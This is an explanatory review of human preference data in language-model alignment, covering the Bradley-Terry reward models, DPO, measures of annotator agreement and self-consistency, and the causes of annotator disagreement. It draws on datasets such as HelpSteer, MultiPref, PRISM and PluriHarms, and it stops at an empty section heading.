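# Human Preference Data and Reasoning Style in Multi-Turn Alignment: The Evidence on Feedback Quality

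## How preference feedback is collected and used in training

Preference feedback records which of two responses a person judged better. Developers of conversational AI collect many of these judgments and use them to adjust a language model (a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time) after it has learned to continue ordinary text from the web. Annotators recruited by a developer or contractor make most of the judgments. Users of a finished product also give feedback, such as a thumbs-up, but under quite different conditions.

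OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern for much later work. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI trained the model on roughly 10,000 example answers, collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and then used those comparisons to guide further training on 31,000 prompts.

Comparisons suit questions that have no single right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which explanation is kinder, because no program can check the answer. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert says comparisons are also practical because people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

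### One conversation, one label

Suppose a home baker tells a chatbot that her sourdough loaves come out dense. The chatbot asks how warm her kitchen is and how long the dough rises. She answers that the kitchen is at 17 °C, she allows four hours, and she leaves for work at eight in the morning. The chatbot replies that four hours is too short at that temperature. In her third message she asks whether to add more starter or wait longer.

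At this point the software produces two candidate replies. Reply A advises the user in two sentences to wait longer and to put the dough in the fridge before work so that it is ready to bake in the evening. Reply B has six numbered steps. It works out a rising time, corrects its own first figure halfway through, and ends with an instruction to shape the loaf at ten in the morning.

An annotator reads the whole exchange, marks reply A as better, and chooses "clearly better" on a scale of preference strength. The annotator also writes a reason for the preference, called a rationale: "B has her shaping dough at ten, when she is at work." The conversation history, the two replies and the mark make up a preference pair.

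The forms used to collect preference pairs differ in ways that change the data. Lambert's *Preference Data* reproduces an early form from Anthropic in which the annotator both holds the conversation and judges it, and can add notes and an overall rating of the conversation. Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to choose one reply, whereas the public comparison site Arena allows ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which reply was preferred.

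The preferred reply need not be correct. If both replies had given the baker bad advice, the annotator would still have marked the less bad one, and a model can learn from that pair. The two replies should come from the model in training or a closely related model, because models phrase things differently and comparisons of another model's replies carry over less well. Developers therefore have to keep buying new labels as the model changes. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000 over six weeks, with a good part of the early batches discarded for poor quality.

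### From comparisons to scores

Training needs numbers, and the usual way to get them from comparisons is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each reply a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability that an annotator prefers A is about 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, since the probability depends only on the difference. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5.

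A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to output one such score. They add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of a reply into a single number. To fit it, they run both replies of each preference pair through the model, together with the conversation so far, and adjust its parameters to reduce the loss

−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

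With the scores above and A marked as the winner, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had marked B by mistake, the loss would be 1.31 and the adjustment would push the scores the other way. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that developers usually train the reward model on the data only once, to keep it from memorising individual pairs.

The formula can account for the strength of a preference by subtracting a number, called a margin, from the score difference. With a margin of 1, the baker's pair has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so the reward model has to score the two replies further apart to bring the loss down. Meta used such a margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because it saw diminishing gains at larger scale.

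Giving each reply a single score involves a strong assumption. It implies, for example, that if annotators tend to prefer reply A to B and B to C, they also tend to prefer A to C. The classical justification for putting preferences on a single scale is a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which holds for preferences that satisfy certain consistency axioms. In Lambert's view, almost none of those axioms hold for annotators, whose preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and mix tone, accuracy, length and taste. The Bradley-Terry model, which uses a single score per reply, is a useful approximation that worked early on and stayed in use.

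### RLHF and DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model stands in for the annotators. The language model produces replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities they give to replies differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents a collapse into a few high-scoring answers. The score is still a proxy, because developers fit the reward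 model to predict annotators' choices, and better prediction does not guarantee a better chatbot.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective, whose exact solution has a known form: the best model gives each reply its old probability under π_ref, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Turning that equation around expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

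r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

In this equation x is the conversation so far, y is a reply and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z is enormously expensive to compute, but it depends only on x. Both replies in a pair share the same x, so Z cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from the other. For the baker's pair, with A chosen, this leaves

DPO loss = −log sigmoid( β log( π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ) ).

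The first logarithm measures how much more probable reply A has become since training began, and the second does the same for reply B. β scales the difference between them and has the same role as in RLHF. The sigmoid converts the result into a probability that A is preferred, and the negative logarithm converts that into a penalty.

At the start of DPO training, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training raises the log-probability of the preferred reply, A, by 2 and lowers that of the rejected reply, B, by 3, the loss falls to 0.47. It also falls to 0.47 if A's log-probability drops by 1 and B's by 6, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Lambert reports that both probabilities tend to fall in DPO, with the rejected reply's falling faster, and that the practical effect is still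 unclear.

Rafailov and colleagues also derived how strongly each pair affects the model during training. The effect is proportional to a weight, sigmoid(score of rejected − score of chosen), which is largest where the model currently ranks the pair against the label. This is sensible when the label is right. But if the model already favours response A by 1, and A is the better response, a correct label gets a weight of 0.27 and a reversed label gets 0.73. The loss for fitting a reward model has the same property, so neither method discounts mistaken labels by itself.

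### What several turns add

These formulas stay the same when x is a long conversation. Software joins all the earlier messages into one sequence, with markers to show who is speaking, and the model takes that sequence as input. Annotators usually judge only the last reply. In some projects they judge the replies at every turn, and the conversation continues from the one they chose. Developers can then split a three-turn conversation into three training items, using the earlier turns in each only as context.

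The judging, however, gets harder, because anyone who skips the baker's second message will miss Reply B's fault. Lambert also relays an unsettled question inspired by John Schulman, a researcher known for his work on reinforcement learning, about whether the person who writes the messages should also pick the winner. That person may favour the reply that flatters them, but having someone else choose is barely practical in a live conversation, which cannot continue until the choice is made.

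Earlier replies also affect what comes later. The baker mentioned her kitchen's temperature only because the chatbot had asked. An annotator comparing that opening question with a reply containing five general baking tips might well have preferred the tips, because they give some kind of answer. This would be a turn-level judgement, which assesses one reply given the history before it. An annotator making a conversation-level judgement assesses the whole exchange, and could see that the question led to advice that suited the baker's kitchen and working day.

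Standard RLHF draws each prompt from a fixed set, so the model's reply has no influence on the next prompt. For this reason, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proposes collecting comparisons of entire conversations. According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), the early successes of reinforcement learning in this area came from single-turn exchanges, and researchers have since devised training losses for whole conversations. Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiments with DPO were also single-turn.

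### Three properties of feedback quality

People who call preference data "good" or "noisy" may have any of three properties in mind.

- **Agreement** is how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. Researchers often report it as kappa, which corrects for chance.
- **Self-consistency** is whether one annotator gives the same judgement on seeing the same or an equivalent item again.
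- **Validity** is whether the label records what the developer wants it to record. Label noise is a failure of validity: the label differs from the judgement it should have captured.

Agreement between annotators is easy to confuse with self-consistency, because inconsistent annotators disagree even when they share a view. If two annotators both think A is better on every item, but each independently marks B by mistake 20% of the time, they will agree on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Either annotator, judging every item twice, would also match their own earlier answers 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model cannot separate differing views from inconsistency either, since a probability of 0.73 fits both a population in which 73% of people firmly prefer A and one in which each person chooses A 73% of the time. Distinguishing them requires repeated judgements from the same people.

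Labels can be invalid even when annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier choices. Three hurried annotators might all choose reply B because its numbered steps look careful, and choose it again a month later, yet be wrong about which reply helps the baker. Two people may disagree because one likes short answers and the other likes explanations. Both labels are valid if the instructions ask for personal preference, but if they ask which reply serves this user better, at least one label is invalid unless the replies are equally good. Lambert lists as open questions whether paid annotators follow such instructions or their own values, and whether developers should treat disagreement as noise or as information. Researchers can measure agreement by adding annotators and self-consistency by repeating items, but to measure validity they need an outside standard, such as the fact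 that the baker is at work at ten.

### Two senses of reasoning style

Reasoning enters preference data from two sides, and "reasoning style" can refer to either.

For annotators, reasoning style means the kind of reasons they give for their choices. One annotator may cite a fact from the conversation history, while another may cite tone or a general impression of effort.

In a response, reasoning style means how the reasoning is laid out, including its length, structure, hedging and self-correction, regardless of whether it is correct. Reply B's six steps and mid-course correction are part of its style, and would be even if the last step had said six in the evening. Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer, which gives raters far more style to react to. A rationale like "B is more thorough" involves both senses of reasoning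 style, and may refer to B's content or only to its layout.

### Human preference data in 2026

Developers now get much of the feedback that once required annotators from two cheaper sources. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, they reward the model directly for passing the check. For other tasks, another language model can compare the responses. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, and that of an AI-generated label below a cent.

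Human labels are still used in training. The last training stage of DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 reasoning model, combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences, and NVIDIA has trained models on a mixture of human and AI feedback. Lambert writes that academic comparisons often find AI labels about as good as human ones, but that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, and AI labels are the reverse. The bias in human labels can only be small by comparison, since his book also describes human preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery. No study has established the best balance of human and AI labels across different kinds of task.

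Preference feedback is also being put to new uses where a written rule would be hard to get right. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a reward model for AI agents that operate a computer and have to repair harm. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of repair plans, then selects the plan with the highest score. The alternative is to give a ready-made language model a list of criteria, but then the weight of each criterion depends on that model's earlier training.

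Little human preference data is public. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and their methods for collecting it. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

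## How far annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Published figures for agreement between annotators range from below 0.3 to almost 0.9, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of this variation comes from how researchers define the label and which items they discard before calculating agreement. Figures for self-consistency are scarcer because few projects show the same item to the same person twice.

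### Kappa and chance agreement

Cohen's kappa sets the agreement between two annotators against the agreement that chance would give them:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items that both annotators labelled the same way, and p_e is the share they would match on if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If one annotator marks reply A as better on 60% of items and the other on 70%, p_e is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If they match on 77% of items, kappa is 0.23 / 0.46 = 0.5.

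The proportion of items that each annotator marks A strongly affects kappa. In the earlier example, two annotators share a view but each err 20% of the time, so they agree on 68% of items. If the better reply is always in position A, each annotator marks A on 80% of items, p_e is also 68%, and kappa is 0. If the software shuffles the positions so that the better reply is A half the time, they still agree on 68%, but p_e drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.36. The annotators are equally accurate in both cases, but kappa depends on how well their labels distinguish items where A is better from items where B is better, and in the first case A is better on every item.

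Two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations for *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a test of whether AI assistants apply a remembered preference only where it fits. When asked whether each pair made a properly controlled comparison, one annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs, but chance agreement (p_e) was also 1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005 = 99.5%, so kappa was 0. When asked whether the user's request was natural and answerable, one annotator accepted 397 of 400 situations and the other 394, and they never rejected the same one. Agreement was 97.75%, slightly below the chance level of 97.77%, and kappa was −0.010.

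When the same annotators judged whether the remembered preference applied, the two answers were about equally common, so their 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985. In the lopsided case, we can learn almost nothing about how the annotators handle bad pairs from a single rejection in 200. The kappa of 0 is therefore not evidence that they were careless, nor does the raw agreement of 99.5% show that they can spot bad pairs.

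Preference labels are split fairly evenly between the two answers, so annotators often agree by chance, and raw percentages tend to overstate their agreement. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists earlier agreement figures of 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for Anthropic's early comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60% for music. If each option is chosen half the time, correcting for chance turns 63% agreement into a kappa of only 0.26, and 75% into 0.50.

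Many preference scales also record how much better one reply is. For these, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared distance between the two labels) / (average squared distance expected by chance).

A disagreement of two steps on the scale counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. This weighting makes sense for grades but fits preference training less well, because most developers keep only which response won. On a scale from −3 to +3, a disagreement between −3 and −1 counts at least as much as one between −1 and +1, although only the second changes the winner.

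### How filtering raises agreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used weighted kappa to measure agreement between annotators in two datasets that keep every individual annotation. Kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref, where four annotators compared the replies in each of 10,000 preference pairs and could declare a tie. It was 0.389 in HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each reply separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores served as the preference. The researchers traced most of the disagreement to taste and unclear prompts, not to mistakes.

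By contrast, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 items. It uses direct comparisons instead of differences between scores, and NVIDIA calculated kappa after removing much of the disagreement from the data, so the rise from 0.389 to 0.890 does not show that annotation improved.

Three to five annotators rated each pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. NVIDIA kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if they were more than two points apart. Otherwise, it averaged the three and rounded the result.

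Suppose five annotators rate an item −2, −1, +1, +2 and +2. The closest three ratings, +1, +2 and +2, are within one point of each other, so the item stays, and their average of 1.67 rounds to +2. The item then looks unanimous even though the annotators split three to two. Averaging all five ratings would give 0.4, which rounds to 0, and NVIDIA excludes items with a final score of 0 from reward-model training.

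The two-point limit can never remove an item with five ratings. The scale has no zero, so at least three of the five ratings must fall on the same side, and ratings on the same side are at most two points apart. Even five ratings chosen at random would pass. The limit can only remove items with three or four ratings, such as −3, −1, +2 and +3, where the closest three (−1, +2 and +3) span four points.

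*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw ratings in an earlier dataset that used the same scale. Keeping the three closest ratings per item and dropping items whose ratings were widely spread, about 10% of the total, raised kappa to 0.843. Then removing the 22% of remaining items whose average rating rounded to 0 raised it to 0.878.

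| Dataset | Label | Data included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Comparison, ties allowed | All annotations | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Difference between two helpfulness scores | All annotations | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Comparison, no ties | All valid ratings | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Comparison, no ties | Closest three ratings, wide spreads removed | 0.843 |
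| HelpSteer2-Preference | Comparison, no ties | As above, without items averaging 0 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Comparison, no ties | Closest three ratings, wide spreads removed | 0.890 |

The filtered figures describe how closely the surviving ratings match. The 0.489 figure is a better guide to how well another annotator would match them. The HelpSteer3-Preference analysis keeps items averaging 0, so the closest figure for comparison is 0.843. NVIDIA also recruited more selectively for the newer dataset, requiring a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code. Wang and colleagues credit recruitment, quality control and filtering together for the high agreement, but they report no unfiltered figure for comparison, so the contribution of better annotators is unknown.

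The same effect appears in a much smaller project. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 items from Anthropic's comparisons, with two students per item. Weighted kappa was 0.43 for all items and 0.72 after the researchers removed those on which the two students differed by at least three points on a five-point scale. They take the increase as a sign that the remaining data is high quality. But removing the largest disagreements should raise kappa in any dataset, whatever the quality of the rest.

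Allowing ties also affects measured agreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and reached 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that works for more than two people. This figure excludes a sixth annotator, who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements, one person declared a tie and the other chose a winner. When both chose a winner, their average kappa was 0.68. In a project that forbids ties, some of this hesitation would probably appear as disagreements between −1 and +1.

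### How many annotators a stable average needs

One way to handle disagreement is to average scores from more people. Broukhim and colleagues measured how quickly this helps. They recruited people in the United States to score replies from 100 conversations on a slider from 1 to 100. Roughly nine people scored each reply. Half the participants read the replies, and half heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

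The study uses the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies and not from differences between raters or from chance. For one person reading the replies it was 0.241. If ρ is the value for one rater, the value for the average of k raters is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The estimated reliability is 0.56 with four raters, which is conventionally considered moderate, and 0.74 with nine, just below the usual threshold of 0.75 for good reliability. Reaching 0.90 would take 29 raters. The estimate for a single rater is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.170 to 0.299, so reaching 0.75 could take from eight to fifteen raters. The HelpSteer datasets, with three to five annotators per item, and MultiPref, with four, would fall in the moderate range if their labels behaved like these scores.

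How well annotators agree depends on the material they rate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored 300 model responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. Raters agree more when some responses are clearly good and others bad than when all are competent. In the 100 conversations studied by Broukhim and colleagues, a single rater picked the same winner as the full panel 76–78% of the time when AI ratings of the two replies were far apart, but 49–52% when they were close. They suggest using two raters for the clear cases and three for the rest. Because they left out offensive and distressing material, these estimates may be too low for contested subjects.

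A reliable average can still depend on whether people read or hear the replies. Readers and listeners judged identical words, and both groups' average scores were fairly reliable, but the same reply scored higher in both groups in only 53 of the 100 conversations, barely more than chance.

### Asking the same annotator twice

Researchers can test annotators' self-consistency directly by repeating the question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants compare the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called a reply only slightly better, they often didn't prefer it the second time. The researchers therefore tested their models only on comparisons where a participant had called one reply much better.

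People seem more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them, though the evidence is limited. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. Of 24 repeated judgements, they gave exactly the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.

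Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether students were self-consistent across two forms of the same question. The students scored each reply separately and, at another time, chose between the two replies. A student's choice matched the preference implied by their own scores 60% of the time (kappa 0.50), only slightly more often than two students' choices matched each other (59%, kappa 0.40).

Some of the mismatches are mild, because a student could give both replies a 4 and still prefer one of them. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, the match rises to 88%. Removing the items on which students disagreed most helped very little, raising each student's match with their own scores from 60% to 62%.

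Changing the form of the question also changed which items the students disagreed on. Only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements in one form had them in the other. If a fixed set of hard items had caused the disagreement, the overlap should have been much larger.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

People sometimes change their answers out of carelessness, but survey researchers have long known of other reasons. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question at different times, their answers were often only weakly correlated. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work on decision-making described constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.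 For example, people choose differently when an outcome is described as a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate", although the information is the same.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that both are common in RLHF data and that developers mistake them for human values. They accept that a choice between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one probably reflects a stable preference. They are concerned about ambiguous or value-laden judgements, such as whether a reply is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

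They divide annotators' responses into four types, each calling for different treatment:

- In a **non-attitude**, no preference lies behind the answer, so developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A **constructed preference** holds some information, but only about what the annotator had in mind at that moment. Developers should ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously.
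- A **measurement artifact** comes from confusion or inattention, and developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A **genuine preference** reflects a real attitude, though possibly an unsettled one, and is suitable for training.

The paper proposes four tests of consistency to tell them apart. An annotator can rate the same item again later, rate the same content in different words, compare two replies in reversed order, or judge several items that involve the same value. When annotators choose between two replies, the first test measures the share of repeated items on which they make the same choice, and a share near 0.5 suggests guessing. For ratings out of 100, the paper treats scores up to about 15 points apart as consistent.

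If someone chooses reply A in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right reading, but object that the same 75% could come from a person with no preference who reacts to wording or position, and the reward model should not learn those reactions.

Testing whether annotators are consistent with themselves would not reveal that two of them understand the question differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean comforting, both will be consistent, but they will keep disagreeing with each other. Detecting the difference in interpretation requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

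### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the replies on a slider from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain ratings of single items rather than preference pairs. A person who gives lower scores on some days may still rank the replies in the same order.

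The researchers used text-similarity software to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. This applied to 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs. A pooled rate of 20% is compatible with this, because the pooled rate weights every pair equally, while the median weights every annotator equally. Suppose one annotator is inconsistent on 8 of 80 similar pairs, and four others are each inconsistent on 3 of 5. The pooled rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%, but the median annotator's rate is 60%.

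The paper's appendix, using the same similarity threshold, reports 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 55% are inconsistent. The median of 56% probably comes from this larger pool, as does the average difference of 23.7 points that the paper gives alongside the 683 pairs. If 547 of those 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 136 would have to differ by almost 60 on average to produce that average. The paper does not reconcile the two counts, so it is unclear whether the inconsistency rate for PRISM is nearer a fifth or a half.

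Both rates overstate how often people contradict themselves, because similar prompts can have different replies. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the 70 pairs with identical prompts but different replies, the annotator may have thought one reply was better than the other.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, since it counts some expected differences between ratings as inconsistency. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and according to the researchers' later analysis, the two prompts in four of those pairs differ in how harmful they are. In one pair, for instance, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other asks the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16. For these four pairs, the researchers expected different ratings and treated a gap of more than 15 points in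 the expected direction as consistent. All 106 such cases are among the 240 that the headline figure counts as inconsistent. The later analysis classes 78 of the 673 observations, or 12%, as strongly inconsistent.

#### The 44 exact repeats

The cleanest evidence on whether annotators agree with themselves comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which a person rated the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into their four types.

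| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

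The paper acknowledges that these cases cannot show how often people change their minds. The researchers picked them from the 136 inconsistent pairs, whose scores differ by at least 15 points, so repeats with similar scores are missing.

The types are also the researchers' own interpretations. They classed a case as a non-attitude largely when they could think of no plausible preference about the content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, ended up in that group. The researchers present this as evidence that the types are meaningful, but it follows partly from how they defined a non-attitude. The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 might have had no preference, been inattentive, or compared it with what other models had just produced. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe what people were thinking and that others might sort borderline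 cases differently.

#### The reactor prompts

In three of the seven PluriHarms pairs, the researchers consider the two prompts to be the same request in different words. Annotators' two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The same annotator gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by adjusting boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

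Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference entirely to wording. But a reader could reasonably see the first request as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering, and their average scores across all annotators did differ, at 79.6 and 64.7. A pair of questions about finding security flaws in an app is a better test because the average scores were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. Even so, 22% of annotators gave those two questions scores more than 30 points apart, compared with only 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The researchers note that seven pairs is a small number and that a single researcher decided which of them were equivalent.

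### Inconsistent annotators and harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the final labels. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / average variance in random sets of the same annotator's scores.

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most annotators had ratios below 1. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The paper concludes that less consistent annotators tend to judge more permissively, so their inconsistency is not random noise that cancels out.

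The ratio may reflect real differences between prompts rather than inconsistency, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives every prompt about self-harm a high score will have a low ratio, while one who distinguishes a request for safety information from a request for methods will have a higher one. The second annotator will also give lower scores on average, which alone could produce much of the correlation, even if both annotators would repeat all their scores exactly.

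The paper's main result is that removing the less consistent annotators reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it for 11. The paper does not show how it gets 18.6% from these counts. It also does not compare either half with a randomly chosen half, so some reversals may come from prompts with scores near 50, where almost any change of annotators could change the majority.

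The average ratings of the two halves differ by more than 13 points. The abstract presents this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but if the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. The analysis also doesn't show which labels are better, because it has no outside standard for how harmful a prompt is.

### Replies to simpler explanations

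Ghafouri and colleagues argue that existing methods do not adequately handle these inconsistencies. Statistical models of annotation can already give each annotator their own error rate, but the researchers object that one general allowance for noise would treat an answer with no preference behind it like an answer that holds under only one wording, although the first should be discarded and the second may be worth keeping. They add that large datasets average out random errors but not a lean towards permissive harm scores. The strength of their argument depends on how sound the inconsistency ratio is.

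Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings than a lack of preferences. The researchers respond that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio, so screening annotators by these traits would not help. But an annotator who passes an attention check may still skim a greeting later, and skimming can produce the same scores as having no preference.

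The larger gap is that the researchers did not train a model. They agree that it is still unknown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent ratings would improve a reward model, and that the effects on finished chatbots need larger studies.

They do make a good case that better evidence would be cheap to collect. They recommend showing annotators 5–8% of their items again, in a different session where possible, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 project. If developers chose the repeats at random, they would also learn how often annotators give the same answer again, which they cannot learn from the 44 selected cases.

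## Disagreement that comes from taste and values

Annotators whose own answers are consistent can still disagree with each other, because one prefers short replies and another prefers detailed ones. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to answer. Developers have good reason to remove noise, because it hides the right label, but if they also remove signal, they train the model on some people's preferences as if everyone shared them.

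### Ten causes of split preferences

Zhang and colleagues, who found low agreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also studied what the annotators disagreed about. They selected pairs on which annotators chose different winners and at least one had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they counted a one-point difference between the two replies' scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. By this definition, annotators split on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

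Simple mistakes could produce figures like these. If four annotators share a view but each marks the wrong reply 10% of the time, they will split on 34% of pairs. The researchers therefore had to examine the pairs themselves. They identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 split pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160%.

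| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
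| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A garbled sum that one reply calls impossible to evaluate | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
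| Errors in a reply | Two different algorithms offered for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators often disagree about how much detail is enough, although earlier studies found that they favour long replies on average. Safety and differing refusals cause disagreement only in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements.

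The table is weaker evidence about annotators' mistakes. The paper's abstract calls the last category "annotation errors", but that category covers false statements and broken output in the replies, which some annotators missed or minded less than others. No category covers an annotator who clicked the wrong button or stopped reading. The researchers collected no new annotations, so they inferred the causes of disagreement without asking annotators why they had chosen a reply. Almost any two replies differ in length or layout, so a careless choice can look like a difference in taste. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

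### Reward models and split pairs

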